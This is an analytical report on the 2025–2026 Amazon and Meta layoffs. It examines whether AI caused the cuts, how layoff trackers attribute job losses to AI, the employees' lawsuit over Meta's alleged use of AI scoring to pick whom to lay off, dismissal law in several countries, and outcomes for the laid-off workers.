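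Adopters were already growing faster than other firms before they bought any AI. To avoid mistaking that growth for an effect of AI, the researchers compared each adopter with firms that had not yet adopted AI but later did. Over the two years after adoption, intensive adopters averaged 10.2% more employees than the comparison firms, and 12% more at entry level. Less intensive adopters averaged 0.6% fewer employees, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. The Jerusalem Post presented this difference as a decline in the workforce and extended the claim to firms that hadn't adopted AI.

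The comparison is careful, but it can't fully separate the effect of AI from other changes at a firm around the time it bought the tools. In 3 of the 11 earlier months checked, intensive adopters already differed significantly from the comparison firms. The estimated gain also reached about 32% after 18 months, which is a large effect to attribute to tools that initially cost an average of $34 per employee a month. About a third of all adopters had venture capital funding. A startup that has just raised money is likely to hire people and buy AI tools at around the same time, and the hiring would appear in the study as growth after adoption.

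The result is hard to apply to Amazon or Meta, mainly because the firms studied were so much smaller. The 1,664 intensive adopters had an average of about 27 employees before they adopted AI, so 10% growth means two or three extra people at a typical firm. Together they employed about 44,000 people, slightly more than the number of jobs Amazon and Meta cut. Growth of 10% across the group would add about 4,500 jobs.

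These firms also buy AI as a modest monthly expense and never have to choose between employees and data centers. Meta, by contrast, plans capital expenditure of about $1.9 million per employee in 2026. The study therefore can't test the budget explanation, and it tests the substitution explanation only for firms that were mostly small and expanding.

Kharazian told Fortune that Big Tech had overhired during the pandemic and that some companies were blaming the correction on AI, while companies that used AI but had not overhired kept growing. His data support the claim about the growing companies, but they don't show that overhiring caused the cuts at Amazon or Meta, because the study did not measure overhiring.

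National data can't show what happened at these two companies either. The United States has roughly 160 million workers, so even if all 40,000 cuts had been in the United States and AI had caused every one, they would amount to about 0.025% of employment. The Yale tracker could not detect a change that small. A national decline in jobs for young developers also would not show why Amazon laid off a particular group of engineers and managers.

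### Comparing the predictions with the cuts

The jobs that Amazon and Meta cut only loosely fit the explanation that AI replaced workers. Software engineers were the largest group in Amazon's Washington State layoff filings, and coding is what AI does best, but engineers may also be a large share of Amazon's staff there. Amazon also cut many managers and recruiters, whose work AI had automated less.

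Meta offers a better test, because Orosz estimates that it laid off about the same share of its engineers as of its whole staff. If coding tools had been the main reason for the layoffs, that share should have been higher for engineers. Meta did move many more engineers into AI training work, but they kept their jobs, and the company moved them because it needed their skills.

It is more plausible that AI tools replaced employees in one of Amazon's later rounds than that they replaced most of the 30,000. The October 2026 cuts in its Stores division included jobs in customer service and seller support. Over a year earlier, Jassy's memo had described AI tools already in use in both areas, and nearly half a million sellers were using the ones that write product listings. By October 2026, the models were also far more capable than when Amazon planned its first cuts. Amazon has not said that the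 tools replaced the Stores employees.

It is harder to judge whether output held up. Revenue kept growing at both companies, but sales at an online store or an advertising business depend heavily on software written years earlier, so damage from losing engineers could take a long time to appear. According to reports from inside the companies, some of Meta's teams struggled after losing 30–40% of their members, and engineers at Amazon complained of an increase in urgent incidents.

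The companies' hiring since the cuts is mixed evidence on whether AI took over the work. Meta did not refill as many posts as it cut, at least until June 2026, which would be expected if AI had replaced workers, but also if the company had overhired. It kept recruiting technical staff, especially for AI. In October Amazon was approaching former employees about technology roles. Some of those may have been new kinds of jobs, as Jassy had forecast, so this doesn't prove that Amazon had cut people it still needed. Meta's decision to let some engineers return to their former teams is stronger evidence that their old work still needed people.

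## How a layoff comes to be attributed to AI

The evidence that AI had taken over people's work at Amazon and Meta is thin, yet published statistics attribute more than 140,000 American job cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2026. Private firms and websites compile these statistics from the reasons that employers or journalists give for the cuts, so a layoff can be attributed to AI without anyone checking who or what now does the work.

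### From memo to headline

Journalists linked Amazon's layoffs to AI more firmly than the company did. Beth Galetti mentioned AI in her October 2025 memo only as a reason to be lean, and she left it out of her January memo. The following Monday, Fortune published *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn’t showing it* (Rogelberg, 2026) under a photograph of Andy Jassy. In the caption, Fortune noted that Amazon blamed bureaucracy for the cuts, then added that they had "raised concerns about AI displacing jobs". Although the caption is accurate and the article is skeptical, Amazon's layoffs still became an illustration of jobs lost to AI.

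Meta's April 2026 memo referred to offsetting other investments and did not mention AI either. Helhoski and VanderKnyff nevertheless called the cuts "AI-driven" in their title, and the headline of TechSpot's *Tech layoffs have already passed 100,000 in 2026* (2026) describes the industry as cutting jobs "to fund AI". Both descriptions are defensible, because Meta's executives soon confirmed that money was a factor in the cuts. But "AI-driven" could describe a company that needs cash for chips or one whose software has replaced its recruiters, so a reader who sees only the headline can't tell which.

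### How Challenger counts

Challenger, Gray and Christmas is an outplacement firm, which employers pay to help the people they lay off find new work. Every month it publishes a count of the job cuts that US-based employers have announced. According to CME Group (2026), which runs financial exchanges, the count draws on mass layoff data from state labor departments and doesn't separate cuts due soon from cuts planned for later. The timing can matter a great deal because some plans run for years. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, illustrates November's jump in cuts at consumer products companies with Procter & Gamble, which plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030.

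Challenger, Gray & Christmas also sorts the cuts by the reason the employer cites. The categories in its *Challenger Report* (2025) include restructuring, store or department closings, and AI, which employers first cited in 2023. Many layoffs fit several categories. Amazon's October 2025 round could go under restructuring because of the talk of layers, under AI because of one passage in the memo, or under cost-cutting because of what Reuters' sources said. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that cost-cutting and AI were the top two reasons that month, but the totals don't show how the firm classified any single company's cuts.

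Employers cited AI for 142,393 of the 692,510 job cuts they announced from January to November 2026, or 21% (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*). In the same months of 2025, they cited it for 54,694 cuts, less than 5% of the total.

The number of job cuts attributed to AI grew by a factor of 2.6. AI's share of all announced cuts rose even faster because the total fell 41%, partly due to a sharp drop in government layoffs from their very high level in 2025. If the total had stayed the same, AI's share would have been about 12%.

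The monthly figures also vary widely. Employers cited AI for 38,579 cuts in May, 40% of the month's total. They cited it for only about 9,000 from August to October combined, an estimate based on the year's total of 112,000 up to July in The Irish Times' *Is AI really responsible for recent job cuts* (2026), a reprint of a Financial Times article. The number rose to 20,992 in November, more than 16 times October's, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026).

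A monthly count like this depends heavily on which large employers announce cuts and how they word the announcements, so it could fall in August and recover in November without AI tools getting worse and then better. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said of November that "what is different is who is citing it", pointing to consumer products makers and insurers.

### How Layoffs.fyi counts

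Roger Lee, a startup founder, has tracked layoffs at technology companies worldwide on his website, Layoffs.fyi, since the start of the pandemic. *About Layoffs.fyi* says the site lists only layoffs verified by a press report, a company announcement or some other means. Lee expects the total to be too low because many layoffs go unreported.

Lee's *AI Layoffs Tracker*, the site's separate AI list, has a broader rule. It includes layoffs that "the company or press attributed to AI", whether the purpose was to fund AI investment, to replace people or to respond to disruption that AI has caused in a company's market. This puts the budget and substitution explanations in one category. Meta's May round qualifies because the company itself connected it to investment. Amazon's rounds could qualify on press coverage alone, although Jassy denied that AI was the reason.

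The rule also allows some circularity. A layoff can go on the list because newspapers describe it as AI-driven, and newspapers can then cite the list as evidence that AI layoffs are rising.

A third tracker, the job search platform TrueUp, reports much higher numbers. CFO Brew's *Tech layoffs are officially getting hard to count* (2026) gave TrueUp's total in May 2026, and Free Press Journal's *Tech Layoffs In 2026 Have Already Overtaken Last Year's Toll* (2026) gave the Layoffs.fyi total in early September.

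| Count of technology job cuts | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger, employers based in the US | 153,536 (to November) | 178,450 (to November) |
| Layoffs.fyi, worldwide | 122,549 | 123,305 (to early September) |
| TrueUp | about 246,000 | more than 135,700 (to May) |

Layoffs.fyi's worldwide count for all of 2025 is lower than Challenger's American count for eleven months of it because Layoffs.fyi leaves out layoffs that Lee can't verify, while Challenger includes plans that companies may take years to carry out. The two probably also define the technology industry differently. All of these totals cover layoffs for any reason, so none of them measures the effect of AI.

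### How much depends on one large company

Amazon's layoffs are so large that how they are classified can decide what share of tech layoffs is attributed to AI. RationalFX, a firm that compares currency services and also compiles layoff data, found that Amazon's 16,000 January cuts made up more than half of the world's tech layoffs in 2026 as of mid-February (LeadDev, *Amazon alone is responsible for 52% of tech layoffs in 2026*, 2026). By March 10, the firm had counted 45,363 tech layoffs and linked 9,238 of them, about 20%, to AI and restructuring (Sherman, *AI blamed for one in five tech layoffs so far in 2026*, 2026).

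RationalFX attributed 9,238 layoffs to AI, so it can't have included all 16,000 from Amazon's January round. Adding that whole round would have raised the AI share to about 56%. A statistician could defend either share for the same set of layoffs by citing one of Galetti's two memos.

In April, *Tech industry lays off nearly 80,000 employees in the first quarter* (Morales, 2026) reported that almost 50% of the cuts were due to AI. New layoffs may explain part of the rise from 20%, especially if the count included Oracle's very large round that spring. A looser definition of an AI layoff could explain the rest.

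Challenger's total has the same weakness to a lesser degree. Amazon's January round and Meta's May round together cover about 24,000 jobs. They would account for about 17% of the cuts Challenger attributes to AI in 2026 if it filed both under AI, and none if it filed both under restructuring or cost-cutting.

### The Financial Times count

The Financial Times analysis of July 26, 2026 found nearly 50,000 job cuts at Amazon, Oracle, Meta and Microsoft. It put the total for all American tech companies at close to 140,000 since January, more than a third of all layoffs announced in the country, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Titans Slash 140K Jobs as AI Spending Soars*. That title attributes all 140,000 cuts to "titans", although almost two thirds were at companies other than those four.

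Amazon and Meta had announced about 26,300 cuts in 2026 by then, or 19% of the 140,000. Oracle's headcount fell by 21,000, which brings the total to 47,300 and leaves two or three thousand for Microsoft. If Oracle had instead laid off 30,000 people, as some lists say, the total for the three companies would exceed 56,000, so the newspaper presumably used the smaller figure for Oracle.

Shopifreaks' *US tech shed close to 140,000 jobs this year* (2026) describes the nearly 50,000 job cuts as about 6% of the four companies' combined corporate staff, which supports the earlier inference that the newspaper left out Amazon's warehouse workers.

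The count lists the layoffs alongside the companies' spending on data centers but does not include the reasons for the cuts. The link between the layoffs and the spending comes from an analyst's comments.

### What employers tell the state

In March 2025, New York became the first state to ask employers directly, on its form for WARN notices, whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to their layoffs. Employers that check the box must name the technology. About a year later, more than 160 companies had filed notices and none had attributed a layoff to AI or automation, according to The National Law Review (2026).

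That result covers any notice Amazon filed in New York for its October and January rounds, so Amazon did not blame automation in those notices. Meta's May round came after the review. In December 2026, Giella still reported no notices citing AI, but her figure seems to refer to the form's first year, so it may not cover Meta.

A company could truthfully leave the box blank. If Meta cut a recruiter's job to help pay for a data center, no automation replaced the recruiter, and it is debatable whether "technological innovation" contributed to the layoff. Lee's rule would still count this as an AI layoff. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer who runs Guardian HR, told Giella that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance on what counts and whether an answer is mandatory.

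Legislators have since tried to get better answers:

| Measure | What it would require | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut, Public Act 26-15 | Layoff notices that address any link to AI or other technological change | In force since October 2026 |
| California, SB 951 | Disclosure when AI or other automation causes a mass layoff, and quarterly state summaries | Signed in September 2026, takes effect in July 2027 |
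| New York, AI Labor Information Act | Yearly reports on AI and hiring from businesses with more than 50 employees | Passed in June 2026, awaiting signature in late August |
| New York, Senate Bill 8928 | Disclosure written into the state's layoff notice law | Introduced in January 2026 |
| US Congress, AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Reports on AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor, which would publish the results | Pending in both chambers |

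Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the federal bill in 2025, and three members of the House introduced a version in June 2026. The bill would cover federal agencies as well as companies. It could be the most useful of these measures in Amazon's case, because Giella doesn't list Washington, where the company has its headquarters, among the states with disclosure rules.

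California's law matters more for Meta, which is headquartered there. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026) notes that the law leaves the penalties and the 60-day notice period unchanged. The law applies when AI or other automated technology causes the layoff, and a company in Meta's position could argue that its budget was the cause. As in New York, the answers will depend on how employers interpret the question. The yearly reports in the New York bill could reveal more because, according to The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026), they would also cover hiring. The sponsors were still urging the governor to sign the bill late that summer, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

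### The case that companies exaggerate

Critics call it "AI washing" when a company blames AI for cuts it made for other reasons. Carl-Benedikt Frey, who studies AI and work at the Oxford Internet Institute, told the Financial Times that he had seen no compelling evidence that these firms were automating much work. He thinks companies announce many of the cuts to "impress" investors. A company that says AI has made it more productive sounds better run than one that admits to hiring too many people or backing a failed product.

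Lisa Simon, an economist at Revelio Labs who worked on the study of AI adoption and hiring, also finds the big announcements hard to believe. But she thinks AI is helping companies get by with less hiring, since their existing staff can do a little more. If she is right, layoff trackers miss this effect, and Meta's decision to close 6,000 vacancies in May is more likely to reflect it than the company's 8,000 layoffs are.

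Economic data also support the critics. The research firm Oxford Economics pointed out in January 2026 that productivity growth had not accelerated, as it should if machines were taking over large amounts of work. In a working paper published the next month, executives in the United States and Europe expected AI to reduce headcount by only 0.7% over three years. Both findings are good evidence against widespread automation, but weaker evidence about Amazon and Meta, which are far ahead of the average company in their use of AI.

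Challenger and the labor data firm Lightcast argue for a more direct test, that an employer citing AI should be able to name the work it changes, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). Galetti's memos don't name that work, and neither does the one Janelle Gale sent at Meta in April. But those memos didn't attribute the layoffs to automation, so the test mostly counts against the headlines that did.

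Profitable companies also cut jobs without citing AI. ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, has profited greatly from the AI boom, and its sales rose 16% in 2025. Fortune's *AI washing and forever layoffs* (2026) reports that it cut 1,700 jobs in January 2026 and blamed inefficient layers. Amazon gave a similar reason that month. A company evidently doesn't need AI as an excuse when business is good, so AI washing is a somewhat less plausible explanation for what Amazon told its staff.

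### Whether investors reward it

The Financial Times found that when companies announced layoffs and cited AI over the previous year, their shares rose the next day in fewer than half of the cases. Over the next 30 trading days, the companies' shares did worse than the Nasdaq, a technology-heavy share index, by almost 10%. The exceptions included Block, the payments company that cut 4,000 jobs in February, and the network equipment maker Cisco, whose shares both gained a lot.

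So investors don't reliably reward AI layoffs, but the results don't show that citing AI hurts a company's shares. Many of these companies made software, and their shares had already fallen because investors feared that AI would damage their business. The shares might have kept falling whatever reason the companies gave for the layoffs. The results also don't rule out AI washing, because executives who saw Block's shares jump may have hoped for the same.

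Invezz reported that Meta's shares rose in March 2026, when Reuters said the company might cut 20% of its staff. Analysts expected such a cut to save billions of dollars, which is enough to explain the rise whether or not investors believed that AI could do the work. The shares fell 9% only six days after the April layoff memo, once Meta had raised its spending forecast, so any goodwill from the layoffs did not offset the cost of the data centers.

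The effect of a layoff on these companies' share prices is hard to isolate because the cuts came so close to quarterly results. Amazon announced its October cuts two days before its results, and Meta confirmed its cuts less than a week before its own. A comparison of share prices over 30 trading days would mainly measure how investors felt about revenue and capital expenditure.

### The case that companies understate

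Companies may also have reasons to keep quiet about AI. Discussing the New York form, Sarah Rodehorst, chief executive of the human resources vendor Onwards HR, sees "real reputational risk in explicitly attributing a layoff to AI or automation" (Onwards HR, *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI*, 2025). The form's results fit her prediction. Employers filing in New York cited AI for none of their cuts, while employers across the country cited it for tens of thousands in announcements.

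The two counts cover different employers, and a form question about automation doesn't cover budgets. Still, the contrast suggests that the reason a company gives for layoffs depends partly on its audience. The same company could exaggerate AI's role to investors and play it down to regulators and staff.

Amazon did roughly the opposite. Galetti brought up AI in a memo to employees, and two days later Jassy played down its role on a call with investors, the audience that AI washing is supposed to impress. His denial is therefore evidence against AI washing at Amazon. He may still have understated AI's role, since employees and the public could also hear the call.

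Meta better fits the argument that companies understate AI's role in layoffs, because the plans for Project OT gave AI agents a much larger part than its executives described in public. Meta had good reason not to tell employees this in April, since it would have confirmed what many already suspected.

But the private plan was a forecast, and the agents fell short of it. A tracker that used the Project OT documents in May to record 8,000 people as replaced by AI would have been less accurate than one that relied on Gale's memo about costs.

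## How people were selected and the legal claims that followed

A company can use AI to choose whom to lay off even if AI was not the reason for the layoff. Twenty-six Meta employees alleged in July 2026 that Meta had done this in its May round, and that its software had disadvantaged people who took medical, parental or family leave.

### Ways of drawing up a list

The simplest way to choose whom to lay off is to close a unit or abolish a role, because the company lays off everyone in it and doesn't have to compare individuals. If a company wants to keep a role but have fewer people in it, it has to compare them. It can use past performance ratings, leave the choice to managers who know the work, or compute a score from data such as sales closed or code submitted. These methods overlap, since managers write the ratings and may look at the data when they do.

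At Amazon, Beth Galetti's memos were about layers and roles, which suggests that the company started from its organization chart. But it must also have chosen among people with the same job, because the layoff notices in Washington State listed hundreds of software engineers at the same few grades, and Amazon kept many others with the same titles. The memos don't explain how it made those choices.

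Meta has used more than one method to choose whom to lay off. In early 2025, before the ten-month period covered by the 40,000 figure, it cut about 5% of its workforce, describing those employees as its "lowest performers". Nicolas Franchet, a senior director who had worked there for 13 years, later sued in a California state court, arguing that the selection was statistically biased against people over 40, according to LatestLY.

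Linh Doan, a human resources director, gave Meta's account of the May 2026 round in a declaration to the court in the 26 employees' case. She stated that business leaders chose people by job level, past performance ratings, tenure, location, job function, specialized skills and the efficiency of the reporting structure, as Sellers (2026) reports in *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims*. The list includes facts about both the job and the person, but not how much weight each criterion had or whether the weights were the same across the company.

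### What the 26 employees allege

The employees filed their complaint on July 13 in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, under the names Doe 1 to Doe 26. All were among the roughly 8,000 people Meta had told in May that they would lose their jobs. In the previous two years, each had taken or sought legally protected leave or asked for a disability accommodation. Ortutay and Olson (2026), in *26 Meta employees accuse Mark Zuckerberg of using AI*, count eight women who had taken maternity or pregnancy-related leave, four men who had taken parental leave, and one woman who had cared for a relative.

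The 71-page complaint appears to be the first against a major American technology company over the use of AI in layoffs, according to The Next Web's *Meta sued by 26 employees who say its AI systems targeted workers*. The plaintiffs allege that Meta used a "constellation" of internal systems to score, rank and select people. They name these sources of data:

- Metamate, Meta's in-house AI assistant
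- "second brain" agents, which employees trained on their own messages and documents
- a productivity score based on keystrokes, screen content, email and browser history
- dashboards of how many tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, each employee used
- performance reviews that managers prepared with help from AI

The plaintiffs say these systems kept scoring people while they were on leave, which lowered their scores, and that Meta did not correct for this before it drew up the layoff list. According to the Miami Herald, they argue that measures of activity served as proxies for disability, pregnancy and family leave. They do not claim that Meta fed medical diagnoses into an algorithm.

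The timing weakens part of this theory, because Meta deployed its tracking software, the Model Capability Initiative, only in 2026. If the keystroke data came from that software, it could have hurt employees who were on leave that spring, but not those who had returned to work in 2025. Claims by employees who returned in 2025 would have to rest on older data or on performance ratings.

Several of the most serious allegations concern managers and don't depend on AI. One plaintiff says his manager warned that applying for leave would "definitely" cost him his job, offered him a favorable performance letter if he dropped the request, and refused to put any of this in writing. Another says a manager blamed his lower rating on the "broken time" when an injury kept him from working. Human Resources Director's *Meta sued for AI-driven layoffs targeting employees on protected leave* also describes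 a scientist who was on approved leave, two days from giving birth, when she learned that her role was gone. In a layoff of 8,000 people, though, some would be about to have a child however Meta chose them.

### How a score can penalize leave without recording it

This example is invented and does not describe Meta's systems. A company ranks three engineers by the number of code changes each completed in the last 26 weeks and plans to lay off whoever ranks lowest. One of them, Cara, took 12 weeks of parental leave during that time.

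| Engineer | Weeks worked | Changes per week worked | Total over 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 26 | 10 | 260 |
| Ben | 26 | 8 | 208 |
| Cara | 14 | 10 | 140 |

The company lays off Cara, although she works as fast as Ana and faster than Ben. The software doesn't use records of her leave, so deleting them would not change the result. Dividing each total by the weeks worked would move Ben to the bottom. That correction would not help an engineer whose disability slows their work every week, because their lower output would still count against them.

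The company could get the same result without any AI. Suppose Cara's manager looks at the 140 changes and gives her a low rating, and a business leader later picks the people with the lowest ratings. Cara would still lose her job because of her leave, even though people made both decisions. Doan's declaration lists past performance ratings among the criteria, so even if Doan is right that no AI made the decisions, leave could still have affected them.

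The plaintiffs have not shown that leave had an effect either. All 26 took or sought leave or an accommodation because that is the basis of the lawsuit, so their number doesn't show how often Meta selected such people. If 15% of Meta's employees had taken leave in the previous two years, for example, a selection made without regard to leave would still have included about 1,200 of them. A useful test would compare the layoff rate among leave-takers with the rate among similar employees who took no leave, but only Meta has the records to do this.

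### Meta's answer and the judge's rulings

Meta denies the allegations. A spokesperson said its workforce decisions "were and are made by people, not AI". Doan stated that Meta selected none of the plaintiffs because of leave, disability or another protected characteristic. According to Wiessner's *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you, proving it is the hard part*, the company also denies basing layoff selections or performance reviews on AI usage.

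Meta's employees sign agreements to settle disputes individually in arbitration, where an arbitrator privately decides the case instead of a judge or jury, so the court would not hold a full trial on these claims. The plaintiffs had already begun arbitration with the American Arbitration Association. They used a narrow exception in the agreements to ask the court to keep them employed in the meantime, and they wanted an independent audit of how Meta had selected people for layoffs.

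On July 17 Judge William Orrick refused to issue an emergency order. He found that the plaintiffs had raised "serious questions" about the merits, a lower standard than showing they would probably win. Their main difficulty was evidence, since they "were not in the rooms where it happened" and had nothing to rebut Doan's declaration. But Orrick added that the arbitration would need to test the credibility of Meta's witnesses, as Black (2026) reports in *'Wave of the Future'*.

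An emergency order also requires harm that money can't repair later. Orrick decided that an arbitrator could compensate the plaintiffs for lost health insurance, leave and stock. Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination* notes that he treated four plaintiffs differently because they held Meta-sponsored visas and might have to leave the country. He ordered Meta to explain how and why it selected those four.

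At a hearing on August 24, Orrick said the employees were unlikely to win a longer-lasting injunction either. The record did not persuade him that they would probably succeed, and he thought arbitration was the better place for their claims, including the request for an audit (Miller, 2026, *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*). That hearing is the last reported step in the case, and as of December 2026, no court or arbitrator is known to have decided whether Meta used AI to select anyone.

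The public may never learn the answer because arbitration is confidential. An employee who proved that a scoring system was biased could not share the evidence with colleagues. Brian Markovitz, an employment lawyer not reported to be part of the case, told Black that he expected the outcomes to be confidential and have little value as precedent. In a better-known case, job applicants accuse the software company Workday of filtering them out by age, race and disability. They can sue together in open court because they never signed arbitration agreements with Workday.

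### What American law forbids and allows

Most American employees work "at will", so their employer can dismiss them for any reason the law does not prohibit, or for none. The law does not prohibit replacing workers with software or cutting jobs to pay for data centers. Union contracts can add protection, but they cover few office workers in the technology industry.

The federal WARN Act generally requires employers with at least 100 employees to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. An employer that doesn't can owe back pay for the missing days. Meta told its employees on May 20 and set the plaintiffs' departures to begin on July 22, 63 days later. The act does not require a company to justify the layoff. New York's form includes a question about automation, but a truthful yes would not make the layoff illegal.

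Anti-discrimination and leave laws limit how a company chooses whom to lay off. Carlton Fields' *Lawsuit Challenges Meta's Use of Artificial Intelligence to Make Layoff Decisions* explains that the Family and Medical Leave Act bars employers from treating protected leave as a "negative factor" in a layoff. An employer can still lay off someone on leave if it would have cut the same job anyway, so the 26 employees' cases may depend on whether they would have been laid off even if they had stayed at work.

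Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 also covers disparate impact, where a rule that looks neutral harms a protected group more than others and isn't necessary for the job. Employees don't have to prove intent to discriminate. The plaintiffs argue that Meta's scores hurt women more than men because women take more pregnancy and caregiving leave. The Trump administration has told federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, but employees can still sue on their own.

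Since October 2025, California regulations have forbidden automated decision systems that produce a disparate impact by disability or sex. The plaintiffs also say that California and New York City rules required Meta to test its systems for bias and that it failed to do so. The New York City claim looks weaker because the city's audit law was written for hiring and promotion.

Laid-off employees seldom have the information that all of these claims require. Federal law partly addresses this for age claims. A company that offers severance in a group layoff and asks people aged 40 or over to give up age claims in return must disclose the job titles and ages of those it selected and those it kept in the same unit. No equivalent federal rule requires a company to list who had been on leave.

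### Dismissal law in China and Europe

Chinese law requires an employer to have a ground listed in the Labor Contract Law to dismiss a worker. Companies that automate jobs have tried to justify dismissals by citing a "major change in the objective circumstances" of the contract. In a case that Beijing's labor authorities publicized in December 2025, a company dismissed a map data collector after moving to automated collection. The arbitrators ruled the dismissal unlawful because adopting AI was the company's own business choice, not an unforeseeable outside event.

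The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court reached a similar result in a case it publicized in 2026. A technology company had offered an employee a lower-paid job after AI took over much of the work, then dismissed the employee for refusing it. Chinese companies can still automate under these decisions, but they bear more of the cost because they have to offer a reasonable alternative, negotiate a departure or risk paying double the normal severance.

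The rulings would matter to Amazon or Meta only for staff employed in China. They would also be harder to apply to the budget explanation, since an employer that cuts a recruiter to buy chips hasn't automated the recruiter's job. In China, the employer would still need a lawful ground for the dismissal, which it would not need in California.

European Union law allows layoffs for business reasons but requires employers to consult workers' representatives before large layoffs, including about ways to avoid or reduce them. This requirement is probably why Meta expected its timelines to vary by country, and it may be why the departures in France were still under way in November.

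### Hiring on H-1B visas during layoffs

A separate complaint concerned both companies' heavy use of the H-1B visa, which lets American employers hire foreign specialists. In September 2025, a month before Amazon's first large round of layoffs, Senators Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, wrote to ten large employers, including Amazon and Meta. The senators asked why the companies were seeking thousands of H-1B workers while laying off other employees, and whether the visa holders had displaced Americans.

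Government figures showed more than 10,000 H-1B approvals for Amazon and more than 5,000 for Meta in the first half of that year. Approvals can include extensions for people who already work at a company, so they overstate new hiring. They also don't show whether a visa holder does the same job as someone who was laid off.

Even directly replacing an American worker with an H-1B visa holder might be legal. The federal ban on displacing American workers covers only employers with a high share of H-1B staff, and it exempts visa holders who earn at least $60,000 or have a relevant master's degree. Most engineers at Amazon or Meta would qualify on pay alone.

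Employees and applicants can instead sue for citizenship discrimination. In February 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss a case in which American applicants accuse Meta of passing them over for temporary visa holders, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Platforms Loses Bid to Dismiss Citizenship Bias Case* (2025). That case concerns hiring, whereas in the May 2026 layoffs Meta also cut visa holders, including the four whose selection Orrick ordered it to explain.

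## What happened to those who left and those who stayed

People on the layoff lists kept their pay at first. Amazon gave most of the affected US employees 90 days to look for another job at the company, and promised in its October 2025 memo that recruiters would give internal candidates priority. Anyone who found nothing, or chose not to look, would then get severance, job-search help and health benefits. Fu reports in *Amazon laid-off workers face stagnant job market in Seattle* that workers there described the first three months as paid leave with no duties.

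Amazon's memos don't give the severance formula. *Google employees join the more than 120,000 tech workers laid off* (Confino, 2022) reports that in its 2022 layoffs the company paid one week of base salary for every six months of service, up to 20 weeks. In May 2026 a Reddit user who had just lost a job at Amazon after more than nine years described the same formula, plus six months of insurance premiums, in a thread covered by The American Bazaar (2026). An anonymous comment is weak evidence, but the match with the 2022 formula makes it more credible.

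Meta's terms are clearer. US employees got 16 weeks of base pay plus two weeks for each year of service, according to Quartz. Meta also agreed to pay 18 months of premiums under COBRA, the federal law that lets people keep a former employer's health plan, normally at their own expense. The pay formula was the same in 2022, but Meta covered only six months of premiums that year. Janelle Gale cited the longer health coverage when she told staff that Meta was trying to make a "shitty" situation "the best version possible", The American Bazaar reported.

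An employee with five years of service and a base salary of $180,000 earns about $3,460 a week. Amazon's formula gives that employee 10 weeks of severance, or about $34,600. IBTimes UK's *Meta Severance Revealed* gives a figure of 26 weeks for Meta, or $90,000. The last two columns of the table add the time between the layoff notice and the last day on the payroll, which was about 13 weeks at Amazon and at least nine at Meta.

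| Years of service | Amazon severance | Meta severance | Amazon, total weeks of pay | Meta, total weeks of pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 weeks | 18 weeks | 15 | 27 |
| 5 | 10 weeks | 26 weeks | 23 | 35 |
| 10 | 20 weeks | 36 weeks | 33 | 45 |

Both formulas add two weeks for each year of service, so Meta's severance is 16 weeks longer until Amazon's cap takes effect at ten years. Amazon's longer notice period offsets only about four of those weeks. Both companies calculate severance from base pay, but many of their engineers receive a large part of their income in stock, so a week of severance pays them less than a week of work.

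### Staying at Amazon, or going back

Amazon has not published how many people found another job inside the company during the 90 days. A low number wouldn't necessarily mean there were few openings, because taking one could mean losing severance. In Cup of Code's *Layoffs 2026*, a former employee in Ireland writes that people who moved internally usually gave up their severance, which after six years was enough for a down payment on a home. The writer chose to leave. Amazon had cut their whole team of about 30, and their director told them that the service was moving to another region, where other people would do the work.

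Some of those who left may return. Ramesh (2026) reports in *Amazon cuts jobs, then turns to former employees for help* that Amazon recruiters were writing to former employees in September 2026, including people the company had laid off. One campaign, named "Swami's Boomerang Reengagement Initiative" after AWS vice president Swami Sivasubramanian, targeted AI and machine-learning specialists. Amazon responded that it had always rehired former staff and that the practice was not specific to AI.

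Ramesh also cites the workforce data firm Visier, which found that companies eventually rehire about 5.3% of the people they lay off. At that rate, Amazon would rehire about 1,600 of the 30,000 people it laid off. In a survey by the staffing company Robert Half, three in ten US hiring managers who had cut positions after adopting AI later had to rehire for the same or similar roles. Robert Half makes its money from hiring, so it has an interest in that result, and the survey doesn't show whether Amazon's managers had the same experience.

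### How long the searches took

According to The Next Web's *Amazon has cut 57,000 jobs*, CNBC reported in July 2026 that job searches that once took around four months were stretching to twelve or even eighteen. Those longer searches can't be those of people in these layoffs, because even those who got their notice in October 2025 had been looking for less than nine months when CNBC published its report.

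The same range appears in Fu's article six months earlier, which attributes it to Laura Close, who runs a career coaching firm for Seattle's tech workers. Close said a standard search used to take four to nine months and now took 12 to 18. In 2025 she had given GeekWire that range only for some "super high-value professionals". CNBC may have had other evidence, but the figure looks like one coach's impression of her own clients. People who find work quickly seldom hire a coach, so her clients' searches are probably longer than average.

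Broader figures are less extreme. Moneywise puts the average American job search at about six months. Anneliese Vance-Sherman, the chief labor economist at Washington State's employment department, told Fu that tech workers were still statistically likely to find jobs but were "having a harder job search than they've ever had". Gonzales (2026), in *Tech Layoffs 2026*, counts about 196,000 tech workers affected by layoffs in 2026 up to late October. Amazon and Meta accounted for roughly one in seven of them.

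Seattle's unemployment rate rose from 4.3% in August 2025 to 4.8% in December, when the national rate was 4.4%. Amazon's October layoffs probably contributed little to this rise, because most of the 2,300 people in Washington who received notices that month were still on its payroll in December and should have counted as employed. Any effect of the two large rounds would have come from the end of January onward.

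### Who found work

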